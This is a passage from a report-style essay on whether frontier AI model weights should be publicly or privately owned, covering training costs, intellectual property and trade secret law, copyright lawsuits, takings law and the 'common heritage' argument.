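# Public or private ownership of frontier AI model weights: common inheritance, utility duties and the limits of exclusive control

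## What model weights are and what owning them involves

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. Together with the surrounding program code, they determine what the model does with any input. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold the weights of most such models, which they trained largely on text, pictures and code that the public made. The debate over who should own the weights is about whether this origin and the importance of the models give the public a claim on them. It is also about whether such a claim would be to a share of the income, a right of access or outright title.

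Whether model weights should be publicly or privately owned became a prominent question in 2026, partly because of the money involved. In October Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering, which commits the company to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing in the future (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders on public shares in AI companies has also brought the question to Congress.

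### How training produces weights

A language model begins as an architecture, a plan in code for the order in which a computer multiplies and adds numbers. At the start the weights in that plan are random, and the model produces nonsense. The training program takes a stretch of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that the model gives to each token that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, the error is −log *p*. That is zero when the model was certain and right, and it grows as *p* shrinks. For each weight, the program then calculates how a slight change would affect the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

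new weight = old weight − *η* × (change in error per unit of change in the weight)

Here *η*, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineers choose. The program repeats this step over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes the resulting weights by hand. What the model learns from any one book or web page usually spreads across many weights, and there is no simple way to remove it.

This first stage, pretraining, produces a model that continues text. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights further using examples of good answers, ratings, and tasks whose results a program can check. Throughout, staff select and clean the data, design the architecture and run experiments to find which ideas work. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that hardware made up 47–67% of the development cost of the frontier models it studied, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%.

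Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 940 septillion calculations (a septillion is a one with 24 zeros). That is the highest estimate for any model, but about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, and many of those are among the newest and strongest.

### Running, adapting and serving a model

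Running a trained model is called inference. A computer loads the weights into memory and turns the user's text into numbers. It passes those numbers through the architecture to get a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. The weights do not change during inference.

A commercial service adds several layers around this loop. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, traces a request through them. A system prompt, a standing instruction that the provider adds to the user's text, sets tone and limits. Safety filters may check both the request and the answer, and the provider keeps logs. The application itself can connect the model to documents, search or other programs. Two products with identical weights can behave quite differently because of these layers.

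A developer can adapt a model by changing the system prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning requires either a copy of the weights or the cooperation of whoever has one, so the difference between closed and open weights matters most here. Closed weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and others can use the model only as a service, by sending and receiving text. Anyone can download, run and modify open weights, whether or not the developer also releases the training data. Licences create degrees of openness between the two. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under a permissive licence. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but, as Nobel and colleagues point out, requires a separate licence from any company with more than 700 million monthly users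 and forbids certain uses.

### Nearly free to copy, expensive to make and run

A set of weights is a computer file. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes two bytes, the file is two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about half an hour to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Copying the file leaves the original intact. Economists call such goods non-rival because one person can use them without leaving less for others.

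Making the file is another matter. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a final training run, the run that produces the released model, like this:

cost = (calculations in the run ÷ calculations per chip-hour) × price of a chip-hour

The number of calculations a chip does in an hour is its peak speed per second, times 3,600, times the fraction of that peak the run achieves. For pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chip, they assume a fraction of 15–35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Applying the same formula to GPT-6 Astra's 940 septillion calculations, at 25% and $2, gives about $2.1 billion. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and probably too high, since newer chips do more calculations per dollar. A chart in *The price of the frontier*, by the commentator Dror Poleg, puts the most expensive run to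 date in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The chart ends in July 2026, before Astra. The largest runs seem to cost between several hundred million and two billion dollars, excluding staff.

The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and models it never released. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (about 23% on final runs) and Z.ai (about 12%), though the error bars are wide. The cost of a final run therefore understates what the developer spent to produce the weights, though it may overstate what a follower would spend, since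 the follower already knows which experiments succeeded.

Company spending is larger still, because it includes serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. He estimates that Anthropic's computing spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. For now, revenue covers much of this spending. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to Forlini's account of the prospectus. Estimates of its future commitments depend on what is included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion, which is about Forlini's total plus the SpaceX contracts and data centre leases that she lists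 separately.

The computers that run a model are rival goods, since a chip busy with one customer's request is not free for another's. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. It also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, well short of one for every person. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call published weights "inert" for this reason. They compare them to a library whose books are free to all but which is so vast that nobody can find a book without hiring a private guide. The books are still a public good, but getting at their contents costs money.

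Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Performance that needs a large budget this year may need a modest one in two years, but by then the frontier will have moved. Any right in a particular set of weights is therefore worth most when the weights are new, and a public claim that took effect five years after release would cover weights that were nearly obsolete.

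### What "public ownership of AI" could refer to

Some people who call for public ownership of AI mean something other than the weights. Nobel and colleagues object to calling a whole AI system "open" or "closed", and divide it into eight components: computing hardware (with the electricity it needs), data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application layer, and the people who do the work. Each can be more or less open independently of the others. Anthropic, for example, keeps the weights of its Claude models closed but publishes their system prompts. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Mistral 7B model but declined to describe the training data. Nobel and colleagues are writing about openness, meaning who may see and use a component, but the components can also be owned separately.

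A right in the training data might let writers and artists collect payment or refuse the use of their work, but it would not by itself give anyone a say over the finished model. Owning the training code gives even less control. Someone with the complete code but no weights has an architecture full of random numbers, and faces the costs described above before the model can do anything useful.

Outputs are the texts, images and programs that a model returns. A customer may own all of them and still have no rights to the weights. But a rival can train its own model on those outputs, a technique called distillation, and so gain some of what makes the weights valuable without copying the file. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing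 models.

Computers and weights often have different owners. Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, customers and competitors. A government that bought data centres would own hardware that models need, but it would still have to train or license a model to run there.

Company shares have the least direct connection to the weights, although proposals often treat owning one as owning the other. A share gives its holder a claim on profits and sometimes a vote. The company owns the weights, and whoever controls the company decides what happens to them. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, a special class of Anthropic shares will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. An outside investor there, public or private, could hold a large stake and still have little influence over how anyone uses the models.

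### The bundle of rights

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights that different people can hold at the same time. A landlord may sell a house but not walk into the tenant's kitchen. For model weights, six rights matter:

- to use them, by running the model;
- to exclude others from using them;
- to earn income from them;
- to transfer them, by sale, licence or gift;
- to modify them, for example by fine-tuning;
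- to destroy them, by deleting every copy.

How far copyright and trade secret law secure these rights to a developer is a separate matter. So is custody, the physical and technical control of the file, although the rights to exclude others and to destroy the weights depend on it in a way that the other rights do not. Someone who steals weights, unlike someone who steals a car, leaves the owner able to run, modify and sell them exactly as before, and takes away only the power to exclude others and to destroy the weights.

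In this hypothetical example, a hospital wants to use a frontier model called Juniper on patient records. The table shows who usually holds each right under six arrangements, though real schemes could vary the details.

| Arrangement | Use | Exclude | Income | Transfer | Modify | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed and private | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company |
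| Private with duties | Company; customers through a service, by right | Company, on permitted grounds | Company, perhaps under a price limit | Company, perhaps with approval | Company | Company, perhaps after notice |
| Private with public shares | Company | Company | Company, with part of the profit to the public | Company | Company | Company |
| Public title, licensed operators | Operators | Public owner | Fees to the public, profit to operators | Public owner | Operators, within the licence | Public owner |
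| Publicly built | Public body | Public body | Public body | Public body | Public body | Public body |
| Open release | Anyone | No one | Anyone who sells a service | Anyone, by passing on copies | Anyone | No one, once copies spread |

Under the closed and private arrangement, the hospital can buy access only if the company is willing to sell, at the company's price, and the company may retire Juniper the following year. Utility duties might require the company to serve the hospital on the same terms as similar customers, or to give notice before withdrawing the model, but the company would keep the weights. Public shares send part of the profit to the treasury or to citizens but don't help the hospital as a customer. Unless those shares carry enough votes, the same people still make every decision about Juniper.

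Under public title, a public body owns Juniper and licenses firms to run it. This is easier than licensing train operators, who compete for the same track, because model weights are non-rival. Three firms could run identical copies at the same time and the hospital could choose among them, though the firms would still need computers to run the copies on.

A publicly built model is one that a public body has trained itself. Its row in the table is the same as the private company's except for the name, because public ownership does not guarantee public access. A ministry can keep weights as closed as any firm does, and whether the hospital gets access then depends on the ministry's rules.

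Open release gives the hospital the most freedom. The hospital can download Juniper, fine-tune it and keep its records in the building, if it can pay for the machines. Open release is also the only arrangement that nobody can reverse, which matters a great deal if the model turns out to be dangerous. Under a licence like Llama's, the developer keeps part of the right to exclude, because it can bring legal claims against particular users, but it doesn't control the file.

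This report uses "total enclosure" for one end of this range, where a company has exclusive control of weights with no access duty, time limit, outside inspection or public share. Closed weights alone do not amount to total enclosure. OpenAI gives selected institutes, such as Britain's AI Safety Institute, tightly controlled access, and Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) that it would embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. How much such access limits a company's control depends on who can end it. Tan and colleagues observe that outside auditors often work with access that the company may monitor and revoke. A company that permits an inspection keeps every right in the first row of the table until it can no longer call the inspection off.

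## What the law lets a developer own

A developer controls its weights mainly by keeping them secret and by signing contracts with the people who handle or use them. Copyright, patents and the European database right give it less control, and courts have hardly begun to rule on how they apply to weights. The extent of the developer's rights also affects the cost of public ownership, because a government that takes private property must pay for whatever rights the owner had.

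### Copyright, patents and the database right

Copyright protects original expression, and in the United States only a human can be an author. Programmers write the code that trains a model, so the code qualifies, but weights are a harder case. The leading decision on authorship, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), concerned a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register with his own machine as the author. A federal appeals court ruled against him because the copyright statute requires a human author (Penn Libraries guide). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*).

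*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) extends this reasoning to weights, because training is "highly stochastic and semi-automated" and algorithms largely determine the final numbers. A developer could argue that choosing the data, architecture and training schedule is like a photographer choosing the subject, light and lens. But a photographer has a fair idea of how the picture will look, while no engineer could predict even one of a trillion weights. Spending money on training doesn't establish copyright either. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court denied copyright to a telephone directory and held that hard work without originality is not enough.

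Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* raises another obstacle to copyright: weights are numbers, not text in a programming language. It also notes that copyright covers compiled programs, which are numbers too. But a compiler translates something a person wrote, and training does not. Developers have a better argument in Britain, where a 1988 statute treats the person who arranged for a computer-generated work to be made as its author, although the government has consulted on repealing that rule.

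Patents protect inventions for 20 years, even against someone who later invents the same thing independently. Google has a US patent on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. But a patent on a training method does not cover a particular set of weights, and the inventor has to publish how the method works. American courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), an appeals court rejected patents that only applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data.

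The European Union's database right rewards investment and requires no creativity, but it may not cover model weights. For 15 years, the maker of a database can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that weights could qualify as a collection of independently retrievable numbers. However, the EU's Court of Justice requires the items in a database to keep some informative value when separated, and a single weight has none. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the court also ruled that money spent creating data, as opposed to collecting it, does not count towards the required investment, and training arguably creates the weights. Even if the right covers weights, it belongs only to makers based in the EU, so Mistral could claim it but OpenAI and Anthropic probably could not.

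### Secrecy and contracts

Trade secret law avoids these difficulties with authorship. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The protection has no fixed term. A developer with closed weights can sue an employee who copies the file, a hacker who steals it or a company that buys it knowing it was stolen. Protection depends on those reasonable measures, as *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) points out, so a developer that leaves its weights on a poorly guarded server weakens its legal position.

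The Act expressly permits independent discovery and reverse engineering, so a rival that trains an equally good model from scratch has not misappropriated anything. The law is less clear about distillation from another model's outputs. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* considers copyright unlikely to stop someone who reconstructs a model, because the copy probably won't share the original's code. Trade secret law might go further. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that copying millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote there. Anthropic could make a similar argument about MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax could answer that customers pay for outputs, and that the weights never left Anthropic's servers.

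Developers try to close this gap by contract. Employees and cloud providers promise confidentiality, and customers accept terms such as OpenAI's ban on distillation. A contract binds only the parties to it, and in practice the developer's best sanction against a customer who breaks the terms is to close the account. Courts also disagree about how far a contract can restrict material that copyright doesn't protect. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced the licence on a disc of telephone listings, which nobody could copyright after *Feist*. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge dismissed the social network X's claims against a company that had collected its users' public posts, partly because the claims would have given X a private version of copyright. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* argues that many AI terms would probably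 fail in court, since there may be no copyright in the weights or outputs for anyone to license.

### After a leak or a release

In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but the copies kept spreading.

The law gives a developer little protection once leaked weights have spread widely. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to bar a man from posting a program that decrypts DVDs, because so many sites had already copied it that it was probably no longer a trade secret. A developer could still sue the person who leaked its weights, but few individuals could pay for the loss. Someone who downloads the file a year later has signed no contract with the developer, and doesn't infringe copyright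 if the weights aren't protected by it.

A developer that deliberately publishes its weights may also be unable to enforce its licence against everyone who uses them. An open-source software licence can be enforced against anyone who copies the program, because copying it without accepting the licence infringes copyright. Without copyright in the weights, a licence is only an offer of a contract. Meta's extra condition for the largest companies may then bind a company that clicked to accept it, but not one that got the file from somebody else. A government that wanted to restrict the use of published weights would therefore need a statute.

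### The authors' lawsuits

People whose works were used to train AI models have filed dozens of lawsuits. Most of the US cases depend on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. A "transformative" use, one that serves a new purpose, is more likely to qualify.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026 (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026). The payment is about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books (AP, 2026). American law allows $750 to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement,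 or roughly $360 million to $72 billion for that many books, so the settlement is near the bottom of the range. It equals about a quarter of what Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic describes the fair-use ruling as the law today, but no appeals court reviewed it, and some authors and publishers who left the settlement are still suing.

The developer also won in *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month. According to the law professor Contreras (2026), Meta won because the authors' lawyers had argued the case badly, and the judge warned that training a language model would usually not be fair use.

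On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the only appeals court decision so far on fair use in AI training. Ross had built a rival to Thomson Reuters's Westlaw search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions. The court held that the headnotes were copyrightable and that Ross's copying was not fair use. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, the court relied partly on a "rapidly developing" market for licensing headnotes as training text. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance criticises the decision for protecting wording that the underlying law largely dictates.

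How much *Ross* matters for frontier models depends on this licensing point. Both judges in the 2025 cases had refused to count lost training fees as market harm. They considered the reasoning circular, since a copyright owner can always say that it would have charged for the disputed use. In a brief in the New York litigation against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, replies that real buyers now exist, citing deals between The New York Times and Amazon and between Universal Music and Stability AI. If the New York court accepts that argument, every licence an AI company signs will make unlicensed training harder to defend. But the Third Circuit took care to say that *Ross* was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes. Earlier in 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *AI Trends for 2026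 Copyright Litigation* (2026), saw judges moving towards agreement that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative.

### Whether weights contain copies

Fair use is a defence for copying during training, but the finished weights may themselves contain copies of the works. If they do, every later copy of the file, on a new server or a user's laptop, reproduces the works again, and the defence for training may not cover it.

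Two European courts reached different conclusions within days of each other in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could repeat. The Munich court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025) and thought it irrelevant that the model stores them as probabilities. A good argument for this view is that a music file also contains only numbers, from which a player can rebuild the sound. The court also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining covers preparing training data but not the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

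In London, Getty Images had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that the weights hold only learned patterns and "do not store an infringing copy", in the passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. The two rulings differ, but the contradiction is less direct than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests, because the claimants argued different things. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that Getty never claimed that the model stored its pictures. It argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in Britain would have infringed copyright. GEMA could show that simple prompts reproduced lyrics. Both courts could be right on their facts if a model memorises some works and only learns from others. A court would then have to decide the matter work by work.

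Neither case is over. *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the German music site laut.de, reports that OpenAI's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when GEMA won most of a second case, against the music generator Suno. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that weights enter Britain only when users download them, while the web version of Stable Diffusion runs on servers abroad. A win for Getty could therefore restrict open weights and presumably leave the same model untouched as a service.

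### What a winning author would get

Copyright lets an author stop others from copying a work and collect money when they do, but it doesn't make the author the owner of what an infringer builds with the copy. If a studio films a novel without permission, the novelist can claim damages, a share of the profits and perhaps an order against showing the film, but not ownership of the film. The remedies in AI cases so far fit this pattern. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports that GEMA won an injunction and disclosure, with damages to follow. GEMA ultimately wants licence fees. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but let it keep Claude's weights.

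American courts can order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies. If weights contain such copies, a judge could in principle order a developer to delete a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission used consumer protection law to make the photo app Everalbum delete models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. A court might also give infringing goods to the claimant, an option that Congress's report on the 1976 Copyright Act mentions. That remedy suits a crate of bootleg records better than a frontier model, which draws on the works of millions of people, none of whom has a better claim to the whole file than the rest.

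The lawsuits may make AI companies pay authors, and could make a company lose a model, but they would not give the public ownership of the weights. Wins for authors may even weaken the case for public ownership, since a company that has paid for its training data can argue that it owes nobody anything more. Whether contributors have a moral claim that copyright doesn't cover is a separate question.

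### The property-rights objection

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Opponents of public ownership can build a strong argument on it. AI companies and their investors spent billions of dollars under laws that let them keep weights secret. Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions more, which exclusive models are supposed to pay for. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, so their commercial value depends almost entirely on the right to exclude others. Ending that right would take the investment, even if the company kept its own copy. If the public benefits, the public should pay rather than make a few firms bear the whole cost.

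The main authority for this argument is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their health and safety research. A 1978 law let the agency use one company's data to judge a competitor's product and disclose much of the data to the public. Monsanto sued. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause to the extent that state law recognises them. It also held that disclosure destroys this property, even if the owner can still use the data, because the right to exclude others is central to it.

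Monsanto nevertheless lost on much of its data, because the Court asked what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed over each batch:

- Between 1972 and 1978 the law had promised confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, so using or disclosing that data could be a taking.
- After 1978 Monsanto knew the new rules and submitted data anyway, in return for permission to sell, so there was no taking.
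- Before 1972 there had been no such promise, and the industry had long been under regulation, so again there was no taking.

Even for the data from 1972 to 1978, Monsanto could only claim compensation, not block the law. The objection is therefore strongest for models that already exist, and it concerns how much the government would have to pay more than whether public ownership is allowed.

Most laws that cost an owner money are not takings. When a regulation limits what owners may do with their property, courts usually decide whether it is a taking by weighing the three factors from *Penn Central v. New York* (1978): the economic impact, the interference with investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. In that case, New York City refused to allow an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. The owners lost because they could still run the station and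 earn a reasonable return. Taxes are not takings either, as the Court repeated in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), so Congress could tax AI profits heavily without compensating anyone. The law is less certain for a tax that companies must pay in their own shares.

### Three measures compared

Suppose Congress wanted the public to benefit from Juniper, the hypothetical frontier model that a hospital hopes to use on patient records. Congress could require the company to serve the hospital or to disclose the weights, or it could transfer title to a public body.

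Courts would probably uphold a duty to serve without requiring compensation. The company would keep the file, its secrecy and the income, and would lose only the freedom to turn away a paying customer. American law has imposed such duties on railways and grain elevators since the nineteenth century. The duty would be most vulnerable on price, because a rate too low to cover costs and attract capital may be a taking. The company might also cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Court treated a rule giving union organisers access to farms as a taking. But the Court distinguished businesses that are open to the public, and the hospital would receive answers without entering the company's property. The company's objection would be much stronger if it had never sold access to Juniper and had used it only for its own research.

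The outcome of a disclosure rule depends on who sees the weights. Giving a safety regulator a confidential copy resembles an ordinary inspection and leaves the company's rights against competitors intact. Publishing the weights would permanently end the secret, as in *Monsanto*, and the government would very likely have to pay if the model already existed. An appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), when it struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them.

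Congress might be able to avoid paying compensation by applying the rule only to future models, as a condition of selling them. The 1978 pesticide rules suggest that it could, but *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) casts doubt on this. In that case, the government argued that farmers who chose to sell raisins had accepted an order to hand over part of the crop. The Court answered that selling raisins is not a special government benefit, unlike a permit to sell dangerous pesticides. Much would then depend on whether judges treated permission to sell a frontier model as a special benefit, like the pesticide permit. The companies' own warnings about the dangers of AI would support that comparison.

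Delaying disclosure would reduce the compensation owed, because just compensation normally follows market value. If AI prices keep falling 13-fold a year, then after two years customers could buy performance equal to Juniper's elsewhere for less than 1% of the original price (1/13², or 1/169).

A forced transfer of title to the government is a taking under any interpretation. The government could still do it, because courts read "public use" broadly, but the president would need authority from Congress. President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without that authority, and the Supreme Court made him give them back. The government would owe the company what it had lost, which for a current frontier model could be many billions of dollars. Unsettled copyright claims against the model would lower its market value and therefore the compensation. The public's contribution to the training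 data would not by itself lower the compensation, unless an earlier law had made that contribution a legal right.

Other countries give governments more freedom over how much compensation to pay. After Britain nationalised its shipbuilding and aircraft industries in 1977, former shareholders complained that they had received far too little. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986) the European Court of Human Rights rejected their claim and held that a nationalising state need not always pay full market value.

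## The claim that weights are a common inheritance

Copyright lets authors act against copies of their own works, but it doesn't give anyone a share of the model. Supporters of public ownership therefore make the broader moral argument that the weights are partly an inheritance belonging to everyone, because frontier models learned from the work of many generations. The implications of this argument depend on the kind of inheritance they mean.

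### Patrimony and common heritage

"Patrimony" comes from the Latin word for property inherited from a father. In the civil law of France and Quebec, it means all of a person's property and debts that have a monetary value. Heirs who accept an estate take on its debts as well as its property. In this legal sense, Claude's weights are part of Anthropic's patrimony.

In cultural heritage law, patrimony also means something inherited in common and held for later generations, which no holder may treat as wholly their own. The owner of a listed château in France may live in it, sell it or leave it to their children, but needs the state's permission to alter or demolish it. The French state can also stop a painting it considers a national treasure from leaving the country while it tries to raise the money to buy it. In both cases the owner keeps title but has obligations to the public and to people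 not yet born.

International law has a stronger principle, the common heritage of mankind. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed it for the deep seabed in 1967, when a few rich countries seemed likely to divide the minerals there among themselves. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted it. The principle has four parts:

- No appropriation: no state or company may claim the seabed beyond national waters.
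- Common management: the International Seabed Authority decides who may mine, on behalf of humanity as a whole.
- Shared benefits: the proceeds go to all countries, with particular regard to the needs of poorer ones.
- Preservation for later generations: the Authority must protect the marine environment, and the 1979 Moon Agreement, which extends the principle to the Moon, expressly mentions future generations.

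The United States refused to sign the convention in 1982 because of its mining rules.

Applied to AI, these rules would give the public less than the phrase "common heritage" suggests. A company with a contract from the Authority owns the metal it brings up. If the record of human writing is like the seabed, the weights are more like refined metal. A similar treaty for AI would give the public payments and some say over who may train models, but the developer would still own the weights. Unlike mining, training also does not deplete its source. Preservation fits weights poorly too, since they lose most of their commercial value within a few years, while the record they came from could last for centuries if people keep adding to it.

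In *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind*, Khong and Su Wai Mon (2023) apply the principle to the basic components of AI. They want to free certain AI technologies from intellectual property rights so that more people can experiment with them, and they discuss open access and open data licensing. Their proposal is closer to open release than to the seabed rules, under which an authority grants contracts and shares out the proceeds. It would also do little about closed weights, because developers protect those mainly by secrecy.

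### The argument in premises

The inheritance argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The abilities of frontier models come largely from a record that people made collectively.
2. People who contribute to a product have a claim on it.
3. The contributors are too many to trace, so their claim passes to the public.
4. The public therefore has a claim on the weights.

The best-known version of this claim is in Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, which describes the resource behind AI as "the accumulated knowledge, creativity and labor of mankind". Sanders compares it to Norway's oil, which pays for a fund that belongs to all Norwegians. He also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the models learned from the "learnings of humanity".

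In the same article, Sanders writes that AI companies have essentially stolen the work of millions of people. That is a separate argument from common inheritance. The law returns stolen goods to their owners, so if the companies stole novels, the money should go to the novelists rather than the public. The inheritance argument works best for material that no living person owns, such as old books, scientific knowledge and language itself.

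### How much the models owe to the public record

AI companies support the first premise in their own court filings. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), Anthropic answered that a general-purpose model required it to collect essentially all publicly available text, and that it collected the lyrics only as a by-product. In the *Bartz* case, the authors' brief stated that maths and science books improve coding and that fiction improves prose. In its *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to keep secret those statements or an Anthropic employee's remark that books are better than web content.

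Critics reply that the newest gains come from sources other than human text. Trask and Strahm's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's statement that the industry has reached "peak data" and Elon Musk's warning that it has exhausted all human data for training. If the supply of text has stopped growing while models keep improving, the improvement must come from something else. Much of it comes from computing power and from practice environments, where a model attempts tasks and a program checks the results. In the extreme case, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and go in 2017 from the rules alone by playing against itself, so nobody could argue that past chess players had a contributor's claim on its weights.

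A language model is in a different position. A practice environment rewards right answers, so a model that never finds one learns nothing from it. Frontier models can find some because pretraining has taught them language, mathematics and code. Developers also build many of the exercises from public material, such as competition problems and open-source software that comes with its own tests. Text that one model writes to train another still draws indirectly on the record.

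The public record therefore seems necessary for today's frontier models, but chips and electricity are necessary too. If "largely" in the first premise means that the models could not exist without the record, the premise is true. If it means that the record accounts for most of their value, defending the premise requires a method for dividing value among several necessary inputs.

### Whether contributors are owed anything

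The second premise is weaker than it looks, because people constantly benefit from others' work without owing them a share. A lawyer may read a thousand library books and then charge for advice without paying the authors part of the fee. Training also leaves the texts intact, so their writers still have them. Copyright has never covered ideas. An earlier version of Creative Commons' *Sharing in the Age of AI*, a position statement from the non-profit behind the most widely used free content licences, includes the line "Ideas and facts belong to everyone" and describes machine-assisted analysis as a legitimate extension of human inquiry.

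One reply is that a model is unlike a reader. Fair use developed around human acts such as reading and commentary, according to *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from RadicalxChange, a non-profit that campaigns for shared forms of ownership. A model takes in nearly everything ever written and can reproduce large parts of it on demand. This scale matters because of what the developer can do afterwards, not because scale alone creates a debt. A lawyer who read every book in the library would owe no more than one who read a thousand, and could still serve only a few dozen clients. A company can run thousands of copies of a model in competition with the people whose work trained it.

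For the same reason, authors can lose something even when their texts remain intact. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, a law journal article, gives the example of artists with a distinctive style, who may find it nearly impossible to sell new work once a machine can produce cheap substitutes. News publishers also lose advertising revenue when readers get a paraphrase from a chatbot and never visit the site. This is a good argument for paying people whose income AI reduces, but it doesn't extend to dead authors such as Jane Austen, who have no income to lose.

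The premise covers the whole record only if it rests on reciprocity, the idea that people who take from a shared resource should help to maintain it. Creative Commons defends free ideas and also holds that those who benefit most from the commons must contribute back. The two positions are compatible, because someone can have every right to use a public path and still owe something for driving lorries along it. In a later version of its statement, Creative Commons drops the line about ideas and facts and puts more weight on the harm from profit-driven AI.

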